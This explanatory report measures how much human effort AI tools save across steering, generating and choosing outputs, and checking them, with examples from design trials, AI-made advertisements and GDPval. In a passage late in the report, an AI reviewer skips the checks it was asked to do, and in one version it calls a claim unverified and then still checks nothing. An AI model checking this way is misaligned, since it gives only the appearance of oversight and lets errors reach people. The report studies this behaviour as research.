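The chatbot clearly slowed down five tasks. They included naming the colour made by mixing white and black (35 seconds lost), naming one Olympic medallist (31 seconds), and deciding what to do in a long version of the trolley problem, a moral dilemma about whom to save from a runaway trolley (22 seconds). The other 13 tasks showed no clear difference. Most of the tasks that the chatbot sped up needed a fair amount of reading, writing or arithmetic, and participants could hand them over by pasting a few lines. The tasks it slowed down mostly had one-word answers. In the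 trolley problem, participants may have had to make up their own minds whatever the chatbot wrote.

The people who had expected AI to save almost a minute were roughly right about how long the tasks would take without it, but they expected a task with AI to take 43 seconds, half the real time. Working with the chatbot did not correct this mistake. In another experiment, people who had to use AI for their first two tasks chose it for 44.5 per cent of the next ones, compared with 27.7 per cent for people who had started without it. The first group was also less inclined to agree that working alone was faster.

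None of the tasks took more than about five minutes, and the participants were paid survey takers with little at stake. The results can't be extended to jobs that take hours, where the same minute of prompting would matter far less.

### A design trial with the target supplied

How much steering adds to total effort also depends on how quickly the person could do the job by hand. In *Does AI Save Time on Product Design?*, Stewart, Anise and colleagues (2026) tested Figma Make, a tool that edits the design of an app or website in response to typed requests. All four researchers work for Figma, which makes the tool, but an outside firm recruited the participants and ran the sessions.

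The trial had 50 product designers and 50 product managers, who plan products but do not usually design them. Half of each group, chosen at random, could use Figma Make, and the rest edited by hand. All the participants attempted the same three changes to a social media app: a dark version of a screen, a new option in a settings menu, and a comment panel that opens when the user clicks an icon. Everyone had a picture of the finished design, and a moderator stopped the timer once the result matched it.

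| Task | Designers with Figma Make | Product managers with Figma Make |
|---|---|---|
| Dark version | 1 min 21 s slower (could be chance) | 3 min 13 s faster (could be chance) |
| Menu option | 1 min 10 s faster (could be chance) | 4 min 34 s faster |
| Comment panel | 7 min 41 s faster | 15 min faster |

The designers clearly saved time only on the comment panel, the most complex task. The managers saved some time on the menu option and much more on the comment panel, according to Stewart and colleagues' figures, although their text says the managers saved time on the less complex tasks. Across all three tasks, the managers saved about 23 minutes. The designers saved seven and a half minutes by one analysis and three by another, and the smaller saving could be due to chance.

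A likely reason is that designers can add a menu option with a few clicks, so they gain little by describing it in a prompt. Participants sent an average of 2.6 prompts for that task and 5.2 for the comment panel. Managers had less practice with the software, so the same prompts replaced manual work that would have taken them longer. In METR's 2025 trial, AI similarly slowed developers down more on tasks they knew well.

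The times cover only completed tasks. Just 56 per cent of the managers completed the comment panel, and Figma Make raised their completion rate by 38 percentage points. The managers who finished by hand were therefore probably more skilled on average than those who finished with the tool, in which case the trial understates how much time the tool saved managers.

The picture of the finished design had the opposite effect, because it spared participants from deciding what they wanted, which can be the slowest part of steering. In a real project they would have had to decide this themselves, often while colleagues asked for changes.

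### Effort per decision

Neither experiment shows how steering grows as a job gets larger. The model that Liang published in March 2026 is an attempt to work this out by reasoning. It treats a job as a series of decisions, such as the wording of a heading or the handling of an error in a program. A certain share of them are novel, or impossible for the system to predict reliably. The human effort is then

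*H* = (*ν* + *c* + *r* + *d*) · *E*

where *E* is the number of decisions and *ν* is the share that are novel. Explaining one novel decision costs one unit of effort. The other letters stand for the average effort per decision that goes into checking (*c*), repair (*r*) and splitting the job into pieces that the system can handle (*d*).

Liang put numbers on all of these except splitting, which the simulation leaves out. Checking costs 0.05 units per decision and repairing an error costs 2 units. The system gets 95 per cent of the routine decisions right, but only 30 per cent of the novel ones. Suppose a job has 100 decisions, of which 80 are novel. Explaining those takes 80 units, and checking everything takes 5. The system gets 56 of the novel decisions and one of the routine ones wrong, and repairing these 57 errors takes 114 units. The total is 199, or 1.99 per decision. The same arithmetic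 gives the simulation's other results:

| Share of novel decisions | Steering | Checking | Repair | Total per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.38 |
| 30% | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.49 | 0.84 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.05 | 1.14 | 1.99 |
| 30%, with a better system | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.36 |

The better system in the last row makes fewer mistakes and catches 80 per cent of them. Repair almost disappears, and steering accounts for most of the remaining effort.

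The figure of 1.99 means that AI adds work only if a decision takes less than 1.99 units of effort by hand. The simulation does not make this comparison, but elsewhere in the paper Liang assumes that unaided work takes one unit per decision. On that assumption, AI doubles the work when 80 per cent of the decisions are novel, and it stops saving effort once the share passes about 37 per cent. But one unit is the effort of explaining a decision, so this assumes that people can make and carry out a decision as quickly as they can explain it. That is plausible for a designer adding a menu option, but much less so for a choice that takes an hour to program. If a decision takes three units by hand, AI saves a third of the effort even when 80 per cent of the decisions are novel.

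The result also depends on the system failing after the person has explained what they want. The simulation counts explaining a novel decision as a full unit of effort, and the system still gets the decision wrong 70 per cent of the time. If it followed explained decisions as reliably as it handles routine ones, total effort for a job in which 80 per cent of decisions are novel would fall from 1.99 to 0.95.

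### Five assumptions behind the linear growth

Human effort grows in proportion to the job in every version of the simulation, because each decision takes a fixed amount of effort on average. Liang acknowledges that this linearity is "assumed into the model", so the result depends on whether the five assumptions behind it hold.

One assumption is that the decisions are independent, so each needs its own explanation. In practice, some instructions are more general than others, and a single request to follow the company's style guide can settle hundreds of decisions. Park and colleagues found developers deliberately storing recurring guidance in files that the agent could use in later tasks. If each instruction covers 50 decisions, steering takes a fiftieth of the effort, but that effort still doubles when the job doubles. It grows more slowly than the job only if each instruction covers more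 decisions in larger jobs. Liang expects this to make only a small difference to the growth rate but does not prove it.

The uncounted effort of splitting work into pieces could offset some of the gain from layers. One developer in the online discussions that Park and colleagues studied reported splitting features into smaller pieces for agents than when programming by hand.

The model also treats each decision as either novel or routine, although a system may correctly guess what the user wants 70 per cent of the time. This simplification does little harm, because effort still grows in proportion to the size of the job as long as every decision has some fixed chance of needing a person. A bigger problem is that the share of novel decisions is hard to measure. Liang attributes the slowdown in METR's 2025 trial to a high share, but METR never measured it. A low share would have explained a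 speedup equally well.

Automatic checks can remove the assumed need for a person to inspect at least a fixed fraction of the output. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) notes that people can hand over a mathematical proof without trusting the system, because a program can verify it, whereas a "compelling logo" takes rounds of human feedback. In a separate calculation that leaves out repair, Liang finds that perfect automatic checks cut human effort from 0.37 to 0.08 units per decision when 30 per cent of decisions are novel, because the system can correct itself. Effort still grows with the size of the job, since people have to explain the remaining novel decisions.

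The proportional growth disappears if one short, checkable goal covers the whole job. Liang accepts this for pure optimization problems, such as making a program run faster, where the person states the goal once and can then rely on a measurement. The disagreement is over how many jobs are like that. Someone who asks for an app that earns $100,000 a year may not realize they would reject a legally dubious one until they see it proposed.

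Liang considers learning during the task the most likely way for the result to be overturned. The model assumes that the system predicts the person's wishes no better at the end of a job than at the beginning. Suppose instead that the first decision is certain to need an explanation, the second has a one in two chance, the third one in three, and so on. A job of 5,000 decisions would then need about nine explanations, whereas a constant share of 10 per cent would mean 500. But checking at 0.05 units per decision would still take 250 units and grow with the job. Learning would therefore keep human effort from growing in proportion to the job only if checks were automatic or the system were reliable enough to need none.

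In March 2026, Liang knew of no system that learned in this way. Agents could refer back to earlier messages, but the underlying model did not change during a task. Long sessions can make steering harder. In the discussions that Park and colleagues studied, one developer described an agent that began to build on its own earlier assumptions and drifted from the task.

The remaining assumption is that people know what they want before they start. Liang argues that the conclusion is even stronger when they don't, because they have to stay involved and react to what the system produces. There is some evidence that what people want changes as they work. *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (2025) describes earlier research on "criteria drift", in which people's standards shift as they look at a model's outputs. *The Boundaries of Automation* (2026) suggests studying this by tracking whether people who start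 with similar aims end up with different ones after seeing different proposals.

Users seem to rarely change their goal completely, at least in programming. Baumann and colleagues found that users changed the goal in 4.6 per cent of the sessions where the agent wrote practically all the code, and in 8 per cent of the others. Far more often, users kept the goal and corrected the details.

People who start without a clear idea of what they want can settle many questions at once by reacting to a complete draft, including some they would never have thought to mention in a prompt. Their effort therefore need not grow with every decision. In the lottery experiment, two choices conveyed as much as a set of written instructions.

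## Selection: generating many versions and choosing

People who find it hard to describe what they want can ask an AI system for many versions and pick the best one. They spend less time explaining and more time looking. Film-makers who use AI usually work this way, because a video generator produces a different clip each time, even from the same prompt. *Designing with Cinematic Language* (He, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with six experienced film-makers and four design students. They usually wrote a prompt, generated still images, compared them, turned the best one into video, and started again if the video was not what they had meant. One director said she could spend a whole afternoon generating variations of a single scene.

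### How many attempts a usable output takes

If a share *p* of the outputs is usable, a person needs 1/*p* attempts on average to get one. They always have to make the first attempt, and with probability 1 − *p* it fails and they are back where they started. The average number of attempts *N* is therefore 1 + (1 − *p*)*N*, which works out as 1/*p*. If each attempt takes *a* minutes of prompting, viewing and comparing, then

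human effort per usable output = *a* / *p*.

In June 2025 P.J. Accetturo, an advertising veteran, made a 30-second commercial for the betting market Kalshi with Veo 3, Google's video generator. According to NPR's *An AI video ad is making a splash* (2025), he needed 300 to 400 generations to get 15 usable clips, or about one in 20 to 27. The job took him two days. If he worked eight hours a day, he spent about three minutes per generation and about an hour per usable clip, including the script and the editing.

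When 5 per cent of clips are usable, a shot takes 20 attempts on average, but about one shot in eight takes more than 40. This variation makes it hard to promise a delivery date.

Generating clips in batches saves prompting time but not viewing time. Suppose a prompt takes four minutes to write, a clip takes one minute to watch and judge, and 5 per cent of clips are usable. With one clip per prompt, each usable clip takes an average of 100 minutes. With four clips per prompt, it takes 40. Larger batches can bring the average close to 20 minutes but not below it, because someone still has to watch about 20 clips to find a usable one, unless software can weed out the bad ones.

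If a job takes *h* minutes by hand, generating and choosing is quicker only when *p* is greater than *a*/*h*. At five minutes per attempt, a designer who could make a change by hand in ten minutes saves time only if more than half the outputs are usable. For a shot that would take a film crew 50 hours of labour, generating saves work if more than one clip in 600 is usable.

### Shots that have to match

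A generated clip can look good by itself and still be unusable because it doesn't match the clip before it. This was a serious problem for *Air Head*, a short film about a man with a yellow balloon for a head. The Toronto production company Shy Kids made it in early 2024 with an unreleased version of Sora, OpenAI's video generator. According to fxguide's *Actually using SORA* (2024), Sora could not carry a character over from one clip to the next. The team described the balloon and the man's clothes in great detail in every prompt, yet the balloon sometimes came out in another colour or with a face on it.

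Each extra requirement lowers *p*. Patrick Cederberg, who handled the film's post-production, thought that Sora followed a request for a camera pan about six times in ten. If the balloon also came out right in half of the clips, and one clip in five matched the previous shot, only 6 per cent would meet all three conditions (0.6 × 0.5 × 0.2). The team would need about 17 attempts per shot, compared with fewer than two for the pan alone. This calculation assumes that the failures are unrelated.

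Cederberg guessed that the team had generated 300 times as much footage as it used, but warned that his maths was bad. The true ratio was probably lower. He also spoke of hundreds of generations of 10 to 20 seconds each, and a ratio of 300 to 1 would have taken at least 1,350 for the film's minute and a half of footage. Three people made the film in one and a half to two weeks, a total of 180 to 240 hours if each worked 40 hours a week.

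Newer tools can work from reference images, which raise *p* but take time to prepare. *A Text-Native Interface for Generative Video Authoring* (Liu, Dontcheva and Li, 2026) describes a creator who typically spent three to five hours designing characters before making any video. Such preparation can save more time than it takes. If a clip takes two minutes to generate and judge, raising *p* from 5 to 10 per cent saves 20 minutes per shot, or ten hours on a video with 30 shots. But the creator's characters still changed from clip to clip, so she had to keep checking them and adjusting the images.

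Matching also makes late changes laborious. Another creator moved a story from Tokyo to Barcelona and had to revisit every prompt and regenerate all the clips. The six film-makers interviewed for *CraftTrace* (2026) had the same problem when they replaced a character or changed a setting. They had to find the affected shots one by one, repeatedly write similar prompts, and check by hand that the video was still consistent. A change that takes one sentence to request can therefore undo most of the selection work. In a live-action film, such a change can mean shooting again, so it may still take less work with AI.

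*Map2Video* (2025) reports a survey of 34 film-makers who use AI. Some had noticed that characters were staying more consistent, but most agreed that a coherent result still took many attempts, manual correction and post-production.

### When another attempt does not help

The formula 1/*p* assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, which is often untrue. *Can It Actually Work?* (2026) tested this on 46 engineering tasks that required an agent based on the AI model Grok to design working mechanisms. Single rounds of attempts completed 15 to 18 of the tasks, a success rate of 35 per cent. If all the tasks had been equally hard, eight independent attempts at each should have completed about 44, but they completed only 24. Many of the remaining tasks were apparently too hard for the agent, however often it started afresh. When each attempt could use the records of earlier ones,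 the agent completed 36 tasks.

Estimates based on the average success rate can therefore badly understate the work. If half of a film's shots have a 50 per cent chance of coming out right and the other half have a 2 per cent chance, the average success rate is 26 per cent, which suggests about four attempts per shot. But the easy shots take two attempts on average and the hard ones 50, so the real average is 26 attempts per shot. A film-maker who notices early which shots are hard can rewrite the prompts or change the scenes to avoid those shots.

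In the Grok experiment, nobody chose among the results, because a test determined which designs worked. People who select outputs can learn from failures in a similar way. *From Prompts to Worlds* (2026), a study of people generating 3D environments, describes a participant whose additions to a prompt had no visible effect. He then wrote a new prompt and got exactly what he wanted.

Other participants in that study often stopped because they had run out of credits or patience, even though they were not satisfied. The number of attempts therefore depends on how much credit and patience each one uses, as well as on how often the system fails. An experiment with AI music is consistent with this. People who chose a soundtrack with VidTune, a tool that suggested prompts and produced more varied music, generated 28 tracks on average, compared with 16 with a simpler tool (*VidTune*, 2026). They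 listened to more music as a result, and felt more strongly that the outcome had been worth the effort.

### Two Christmas advertisements

The McDonald's advertisement of December 2025 has the highest reported labour for its length. At 40 hours a week, the team's fifty person-weeks come to 2,000 hours, or about 44 hours per second of film. Bridge's longer account instead gives seven weeks with up to ten specialists, which would be up to 2,800 hours, not counting hours worked in place of sleep.

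According to Bridge, the team generated thousands of takes. If there were 5,000, the work averaged 24 minutes per take, but most of that time probably wasn't spent on selection. Specialists also repaired the output by combining images, correcting the lighting and physics, and removing visual errors. The brief made selection harder, because McDonald's and its agency had precise requirements for every scene and wanted slush and gloom, while the models kept producing a picture-book white Christmas. In a post quoted by TechSpot, the makers also mention countless takes to keep the film continuous from shot to shot.

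Bridge's count of 2,000 hours includes only her company's AI and post-production specialists, who she says worked closely with the directors. The directors dispute this. One told PetaPixel, for its article *Filmmakers Behind Hideous AI-Generated McDonald’s Ad Insist ‘AI Didn’t Make It’*, that Bridge's team finished the film without the directors' creative input. The credits in Campaign Brief's *McDonald’s Netherlands embraces the “terrible” side of Christmas in new AI spot* also list a marketing manager at McDonald's, the agency's creative chief and a producer, roles that a filmed advertisement would have needed too.

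Whether the job took more hours than a traditional shoot, as Bridge claims, depends on what counts as the shoot. A crew of 50 filming for four ten-hour days would also put in 2,000 hours. Her claim is believable if she means the filming days of a modest production, but much less so if the comparison includes casting, sets, costumes, editing and visual effects, or if the filmed version would have had the same crowds and streets.

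Coca-Cola's Christmas advertisement of the same year involved far more clips. TheWrap's *How Coca-Cola Made Its AI Christmas Ad With 5 Specialists* (2025) reports, from the company's own making-of video, that five AI specialists sorted through more than 70,000 clips in 30 days. If all five worked eight hours every day, they put in 1,200 hours, or about 62 seconds per clip. With weekends off, it is about 45 seconds. That time would have to cover prompting, viewing, choosing, colour correction and cleaning up the images.

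The specialists can hardly have studied most of the clips, so either they generated them in large batches and rejected most at a glance, or other people helped. Landymore, in *Coke’s New AI-Generated Ad Required 100 Staff and 70,000 AI-Generated Clips*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that around 100 people worked on the campaign. If all of them had worked on it full-time for the whole month, the total would have been 24,000 hours, 20 times the 1,200 hours the five specialists could have worked. The real total must lie between these two figures, since many of the 100 probably contributed only a few days.

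The number of clips is also a poor guide to how often the model failed. Tom's Guide's *Coca-Cola turns to AI for its Christmas ad in 2025* (2025) reports 5,000 video segments and two months of work, but these figures seem to describe the company's 2024 advertisement. If so, the number of clips grew 14-fold in a year while the tools improved and the production time halved. The number probably grew because clips had become cheap enough to generate in bulk.

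### Productions by small teams

Other makers report much less labour. *AI Creators Want You to Know AI Filmmaking Is Still 'F--king Hard'* (Seitz, 2026) covers a conference where David Bianchi of the production company Exertion Films described a clip of 3 minutes 38 seconds. The clip took 1,200 renders and more than 200 hours of work from a team of four, or about ten minutes per render. *A director generated 3,229 AI shots to make one film* (Dean, 2026) reports that Kévin Mendiboure spent 242 hours making the short film *Catacombs* alone, or four and a half minutes per generation. A user of the AI video platform Higgsfield, van gogh pretzel 1998, remade the short film *Next Floor* in about 120 hours with almost 1,000 generated images and videos, or about seven minutes each.

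The lowest ratio of versions generated to versions used, four to one, comes from invideo, a company that sells video software. Its *AI Filmmaking* describes a three-minute animated episode that two people made in two days for $950, using 41 of the 164 clips they generated. The company advises users to settle the look of the characters before generating any video, and to explore ideas with still images, which cost less. Its figures vary a lot, however, and a 90-second film took about 400 generations, more than twice as many for half the length.

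*Hell Grind*, a 95-minute fantasy film, is by far the longest of these productions. Higgsfield showed it in May 2026 at an event near the Cannes Film Festival. Creative Bloq's *The future is one person making a whole film* reports that 15 people made it in 14 days for about $500,000, of which $400,000 paid for computing. The 253 final shots in the first 25 minutes took 16,181 generations, or about 64 per shot. Spencer, in *AI feature film opens in Cannes (but not at Cannes!)*, adds that the team had to rework clips until neighbouring ones matched.

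The prompts were often around 3,000 words long. At that length, the prompts for the first 25 minutes alone would add up to about 48 million words, so the team must have copied most of the text from one prompt to the next. Creative Bloq mentions standard openings that set the style, camera, lens and lighting. Reusing text lets a team generate thousands of clips from detailed prompts without spending all its time directing the model.

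Fifteen people working eight hours a day for 14 days put in 1,680 hours. If the rest of the film needed as many generations per minute as the opening, the team made about 61,000 generations, at 1.6 minutes of work each. The true labour was probably higher, because the 14 days may not include pre-production. The company's announcement, in The Philippine Herald's *Trailer Launched For History-Making AI Feature Film, Hell Grind*, calls them a "generation window". Higgsfield's production diary, *World's First Ever 80 Minute AI Film*, also describes a pre-production stage in which the team wrote the script and divided up the shots. Bleasdale, in *The sheer hell of Hell Grind, a fully AI-generated movie*, also finds it unclear whether the two weeks include the writing.

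Another of the film's figures may have been calculated rather than measured. *The AI Movie ‘Hell Grind’ Made Me Feel Something Real* (2026) says that the team generated around 100 hours of footage. This is almost exactly 64 times the film's 95 minutes, so someone may have applied the ratio from the opening to the whole film. If each generation lasted about 15 seconds, as Creative Bloq reports, the first 25 minutes alone would have produced 67 hours.

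The table compares the productions. An asterisk marks hours estimated from the number of people and the days or weeks they worked, at eight hours a day or 40 hours a week. The other hours are the makers' own figures.

| Production | Finished length | Outputs generated | Hours of work | Minutes of work per output | Hours per finished minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Air Head*, 2024 | 1.5 min | Hundreds or more | 180–240* (3 people) | Unclear | 120–160 |
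| Kalshi, 2025 | 30 s | 300–400 | 16* (1 person) | 3 | 32 |
| Coca-Cola, 2025 | About 1 min | 70,000 | 1,200* (5 of about 100 people) | 1 | 1,200 |
| McDonald's, 2025 | 45 s | Thousands | 2,000* (10 people) | Unclear | 2,700 |
| invideo episode | 3 min | 164 | 32* (2 people) | 12 | 11 |
| *Next Floor* | Short film | Almost 1,000 | 120 (1 person) | 7 | Unclear |
| *Catacombs*, 2026 | Short film | 3,229 | 242 (1 person) | 4.5 | Unclear |
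| Exertion Films, 2026 | 3 min 38 s | 1,200 | More than 200 (4 people) | 10 | 55 |
| *Hell Grind*, 2026 | 95 min | About 61,000 (estimate) | 1,680* (15 people) | 1.6 | 18 |

Work per output varies by a factor of about 12, but work per finished minute varies by a factor of about 250. Much of the difference comes from how many outputs the makers generated. Coca-Cola's team generated more than 1,000 clips per second of film, though the campaign had more than one version, while invideo's team generated fewer than one clip per second. Large brands probably reject clips that a small studio would accept. The McDonald's team also spent much of its time on repair. The Kalshi commercial jumped between unrelated, deliberately absurd scenes, so hardly any of its clips had to match, which made it easier to produce.

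### What the work would have taken without AI

Almost all of these figures come from people with a stake in them. Bridge was answering critics who thought her team had typed a few prompts, and Bianchi told his audience he wanted to dispel the notion that AI cinema is easy, so both had reason to stress long hours. Higgsfield and invideo sell the tools, so they have reason to stress how little their productions required. In TheWrap's *The Company Behind AI Film ‘Hell Grind’*, Higgsfield's chief executive says the company is in the business of distributing tools, not creating content. The estimate that a comparable conventional film would cost $50 million is Higgsfield's own.

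Some reports give only calendar time. Caixin's *China’s Short-Drama Makers Rush to Ride AI Boom as Production Costs Plunge* (2026) reports that an AI short drama takes less than five days, where live action usually takes 15 to 30, and costs about a tenth as much. The saving in labour could be larger or smaller than these figures suggest, depending on the size of the crews. By contrast, Ars Technica's *Why Darren Aronofsky thought an AI-generated historical docudrama was a good idea* (2026) cites a source on the production of *On This Day... 1776*, a series of short AI videos about the American Revolution, who said that each video of a few minutes took weeks and often ran up against its deadline. The amount of labour again depends on the size of the crew.

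Some of the cheap productions almost certainly saved labour compared with filming the same script. Bianchi estimated that a conventional version of his clip would have cost $1.5 to 2 million, against $2,500 with AI. The $2,500 covers only the video generator's credits, but paying the team $50 an hour for 200 hours would add only $10,000. Even if just a tenth of the conventional budget went on wages, at $100 an hour, it would pay for at least 1,500 hours of work. His estimate would have to be far too high for the AI version to have taken more labour. The same holds for *Hell Grind*. Even if the team worked three times as long as the table's estimate, a live-action crew of 100 would work as many hours in five ten-hour days.

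That comparison assumes that someone would otherwise have filmed the script. *Catacombs* was a ten-year-old idea that Mendiboure had not been able to turn into a film, and without AI it would not have been made. The 242 hours he spent on it are therefore additional work, even if AI made each minute of the film far quicker to produce.

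## Checking and repairing the output

A film-maker can see at a glance that a character's balloon has changed colour and reject the clip. Most written work is harder to judge. For example, a wrong revenue figure in a report looks the same as a correct one. To check it, a reader has to look it up in the company's accounts, which is most of the work of writing the line oneself.

People who do a job by hand check much of it as they go, and they remember where each figure came from and which sources they rejected. Someone who receives a finished draft has to reconstruct all of this, and it is hard to tell where to start when the draft is well written. Omissions are even harder to notice because the reader has to know what should have been there. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) had professionals compare AI models' work with that of human experts. Its breakdown of the graders'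 complaints found that GPT-5, a 2025 model from OpenAI, had left out required content in 5.4 per cent of its outputs and made factual errors in 2.2 per cent.

### Checking as a search

Lijo treats checking as a search for an error that may or may not be there. The mathematics comes from search theory, which the US Navy used in the 1940s. If a draft contains an error, the chance of finding it within *V* minutes is

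1 − e^(−*V*/*κ*),

where *κ* is the average time it takes to find an error. If *κ* is 5 minutes, a reader finds 63 per cent of errors within 5 minutes, 86 per cent within 10 and 95 per cent within 15, so each extra minute finds fewer than the one before.

Another minute of checking is worthwhile only if it is expected to save more than a minute of later work. In Lijo's example, an error takes 10 minutes to repair if the reader finds it and 600 minutes to undo if the reader misses it, so finding it saves 590 minutes. A reader who needs 5 minutes on average to find an error has about a one in five chance of finding it in the next minute. The expected saving from that minute is therefore about 118 minutes times the chance that the draft still contains an error, so checking is worthwhile only while that chance is above 1 in 118, or 0.85 per cent.

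In general, with *R* for the repair time and *c* for the time an escaped error takes to undo, the threshold is

*q*† = *κ* / (*c* − *R*).

If the share *q* of drafts that are wrong is above the threshold *q*†, the best checking time is *κ* · ln(*q*/*q*†). Below the threshold, checking takes more time than it saves, so the worker should skip it.

Suppose a task takes 20 minutes by hand, and steering the AI and waiting for it take 10. With Lijo's values, the average times come out as follows:

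| Share of drafts with an error | Checking | Repair | Total worker time | Share of errors that escape, per product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 17.8 min | 2.9 min | 30.7 min | 0.85% |
| 10% | 12.3 min | 0.9 min | 23.3 min | 0.85% |
| 1% | 0.8 min | Under 0.1 min | 10.8 min | 0.85% |
| 0.1% | None | None | 10 min | 0.1% |

AI makes the 20-minute task about three minutes longer when one draft in ten is wrong, and almost halves the time when one in a hundred is wrong. It neither saves nor adds time when about 6 per cent of drafts are wrong. These figures count only worker time, so the comparison is fair only if work done by hand lets through errors at the same rate. Someone whose own work contains an error 2 per cent of the time would gain more from AI, because each extra percentage point of errors that get through adds six minutes of repair per task.

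A better model makes the work faster, but the finished products are no less likely to contain errors until the model is good enough to use unchecked (last column). Careful workers always stop checking once the chance of a remaining error has fallen to 0.85 per cent, so they check less when the model is better.

Checking time also falls more slowly than accuracy figures suggest. Cutting the error rate from 10 to 1 per cent saves about 11.5 minutes of checking. If the stakes were so high that even a model with 1 per cent errors needed thorough checking, cutting the rate to 0.1 per cent would save another 11.5 minutes, although accuracy would rise by nine percentage points in the first case and only 0.9 in the second.

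Making errors easier to find improves both speed and quality. If the average search took one minute instead of five, for example because every figure linked to its source, the task with 10 per cent wrong drafts would take 15 minutes instead of 23, and only a fifth as many errors would escape. The time needed to undo an escaped error matters as much. If it were one hour instead of ten, the threshold for checking would rise to 10 per cent, and a model that got one draft in ten wrong would not need checking.

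People need evidence about the error rate before they can decide not to check, and they can get it only by checking. To be 95 per cent confident that a model's error rate is below the 0.85 per cent threshold, a worker would have to check 352 drafts of the same kind of task and find no errors.

The model simplifies a lot by assuming that each draft has at most one error that matters, that repairs always succeed, and that the reader never spends time on a false alarm. The simple formula for checking time no longer held when Lijo tried other search curves. No one has yet run a study with people to test the prediction that better AI models leave the escaped errors unchanged.

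### Trusting the system too much

The worked example assumes that workers know how often the drafts are wrong. A worker who believed the rate was 1 per cent when it was really 10 would check for about 50 seconds instead of 12 minutes, and would finish the task in 11 minutes, compared with 23 for a colleague who knew the true rate. But 8.5 per cent of the worker's finished products would contain an error, ten times the colleague's rate. The average task would take 62 minutes for the trusting worker and 28 for the colleague, including the time somebody later spends undoing the errors.

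Trusting a model too little does less damage than trusting it too much. A worker who expects 10 per cent errors from a model that makes 1 per cent spends far too long checking, but loses only about 7 minutes per task, compared with 33 for a worker who trusts the model too much. Lijo proves that, whatever the shape of the search curve, too much trust never makes the work slower and never makes it better.

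Lijo tested this prediction on an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, rather than on people. The reviewer received one-page briefs with nine figures from company filings, and could look up the originals. Its instructions counted each lookup as 3 minutes of work and each missed error as ten hours. Three in ten briefs contained a planted error. When the instructions gave the true error rate, no wrong figure got through. When they gave a rate of 3 per cent, the reviewer looked up nothing in 29 of 40 briefs, and 22.5 per cent of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. By the times in its instructions, the reviewer saved 21 minutes of checking per brief but caused 135 minutes of later work.

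In a third version, instructing the reviewer to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified did not help. In 26 of 40 cases, it described the 3 per cent figure as unverified and then checked nothing. The experiment covers one model and one kind of brief and cannot show how people behave, but it is relevant to the many companies that now use one AI model to check another.

The closest evidence about people comes from Dell'Acqua and colleagues' experiment with management consultants. On a task that suited GPT-4 badly, consultants who had the model and an introduction to prompting finished sooner than those without GPT-4 but were more often wrong. Consultants who had GPT-4 without the introduction took 30.9 minutes and were right 70.6 per cent of the time, which was slower but more accurate than the group with the introduction. The introduction may have made consultants trust the model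 more. On tasks that suited GPT-4, consultants who used it were 25 per cent faster, and graders scored their work at least 30 per cent higher.

Either too much trust or low stakes would explain the result on the badly suited task. A wrong answer in an experiment harms no client, and Lijo's formula implies that a worker with little to lose should check little. The published data do not separate the two explanations, but an experiment could, by varying the reward for a right answer or by telling some consultants how often the model gets this kind of task wrong.

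### Review and redoing in 44 occupations

Patwardhan and colleagues at OpenAI measured how long checking takes across much of office work. Professionals in 44 occupations, with 14 years of experience on average, built tasks from their own work, with products such as slide decks, spreadsheets and legal documents. The researchers analysed time on 220 of these tasks. The experts estimated that a task took 404 minutes on average by hand, and colleagues reviewed these estimates. GPT-5 took about four and a half minutes, making it 90 times as fast. OpenAI's announcement advertised frontier models as roughly 100 times as fast as experts.

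That figure excludes everything a person does after the model stops. Experts took 109 minutes on average to assess a task's output when they saw it for the first time. Patwardhan and colleagues then calculated the time for a simple routine in which an expert asks the model once, reviews the result, and does the whole job by hand if the result is not good enough:

expected time = model time + review time + (1 − *w*) × time by hand

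Here *w* is the share of tasks on which graders preferred the model's work to the human expert's. For GPT-5 it was 39 per cent, so a task takes 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes. That is 1.12 times as fast as working by hand. If the expert instead keeps asking for new versions until one is good enough, the task takes (4.5 + 109) / 0.39, or 291 minutes, which is 1.39 times as fast as working by hand.

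| Model | Preferred to the expert's work | Speed of the model alone | One attempt, then redo by hand | Repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327× | 0.87× | 0.46× |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186× | 1.02× | 1.06× |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161× | 1.08× | 1.28× |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90× | 1.12× | 1.39× |

A value below 1 means a slowdown. GPT-4o produced its output fastest, but an expert who relied on it would have taken longer than one working without it, and twice as long if they kept retrying. When review takes 109 minutes, relying on the model saves time only if it succeeds on more than about 28 per cent of tasks.

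The estimates for GPT-5 are probably too low in one respect, because they assume that an expert discards every output that does not beat a human expert's. When other experts rated the losing outputs, they called about 29 per cent of them bad or catastrophic, and 23 per cent better than the human version after all. Most of the rest were usable but weaker. If experts redid only the bad and catastrophic ones, at most 18 per cent of tasks, the speedup would be about 2.2 times, though some of the accepted work would be worse than an expert's own. Experts might also repair a draft rather than start again. Lijo therefore gives a range of 1.12 to 3.56 times, where the top value assumes that no output needs repair.

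Other simplifications make AI look better than it is. The formula leaves out steering, and the tasks came with full instructions already written. When the researchers cut the instructions to 42 per cent of their length, GPT-5's results got worse. The formula also assumes that reviewers never miss anything, although two experts who compared the same pair of products agreed on which was better only 71 per cent of the time. Averages also obscure rare disasters. Experts rated about 3 per cent of GPT-5's losing outputs as catastrophic, for example because they contained a wrong diagnosis or recommended fraud.

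The figures for repeated attempts are too optimistic if the model cannot do some tasks at all, as with the hardest film shots. Patwardhan and colleagues expect the figures to be too pessimistic, because an expert would improve the prompt after each failure and review faster the next time.

Newer models succeed much more often. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2* gives a success rate of 70.9 per cent for GPT-5.2, and *Introducing GPT-5.5* gives 84.9 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 80.3 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. OpenAI also reports that GPT-5.2 produced its outputs at more than 11 times experts' speed, but that figure covers only the model's own work. The conference version of the study by Patwardhan and colleagues still gives speedups that include review and redoing only for models up to GPT-5. If a review still takes 109 minutes and experts redo the 15.1 per cent of tasks on which GPT-5.5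 fell short, a task averages about 170 minutes of an expert's time. Leaving out waiting time, that is 2.4 times as fast as working by hand, compared with 1.14 times for GPT-5. Part of the improvement may come from the scoring, since the newer rates count a tie with the expert as a success, whereas the 2025 formula required a win.

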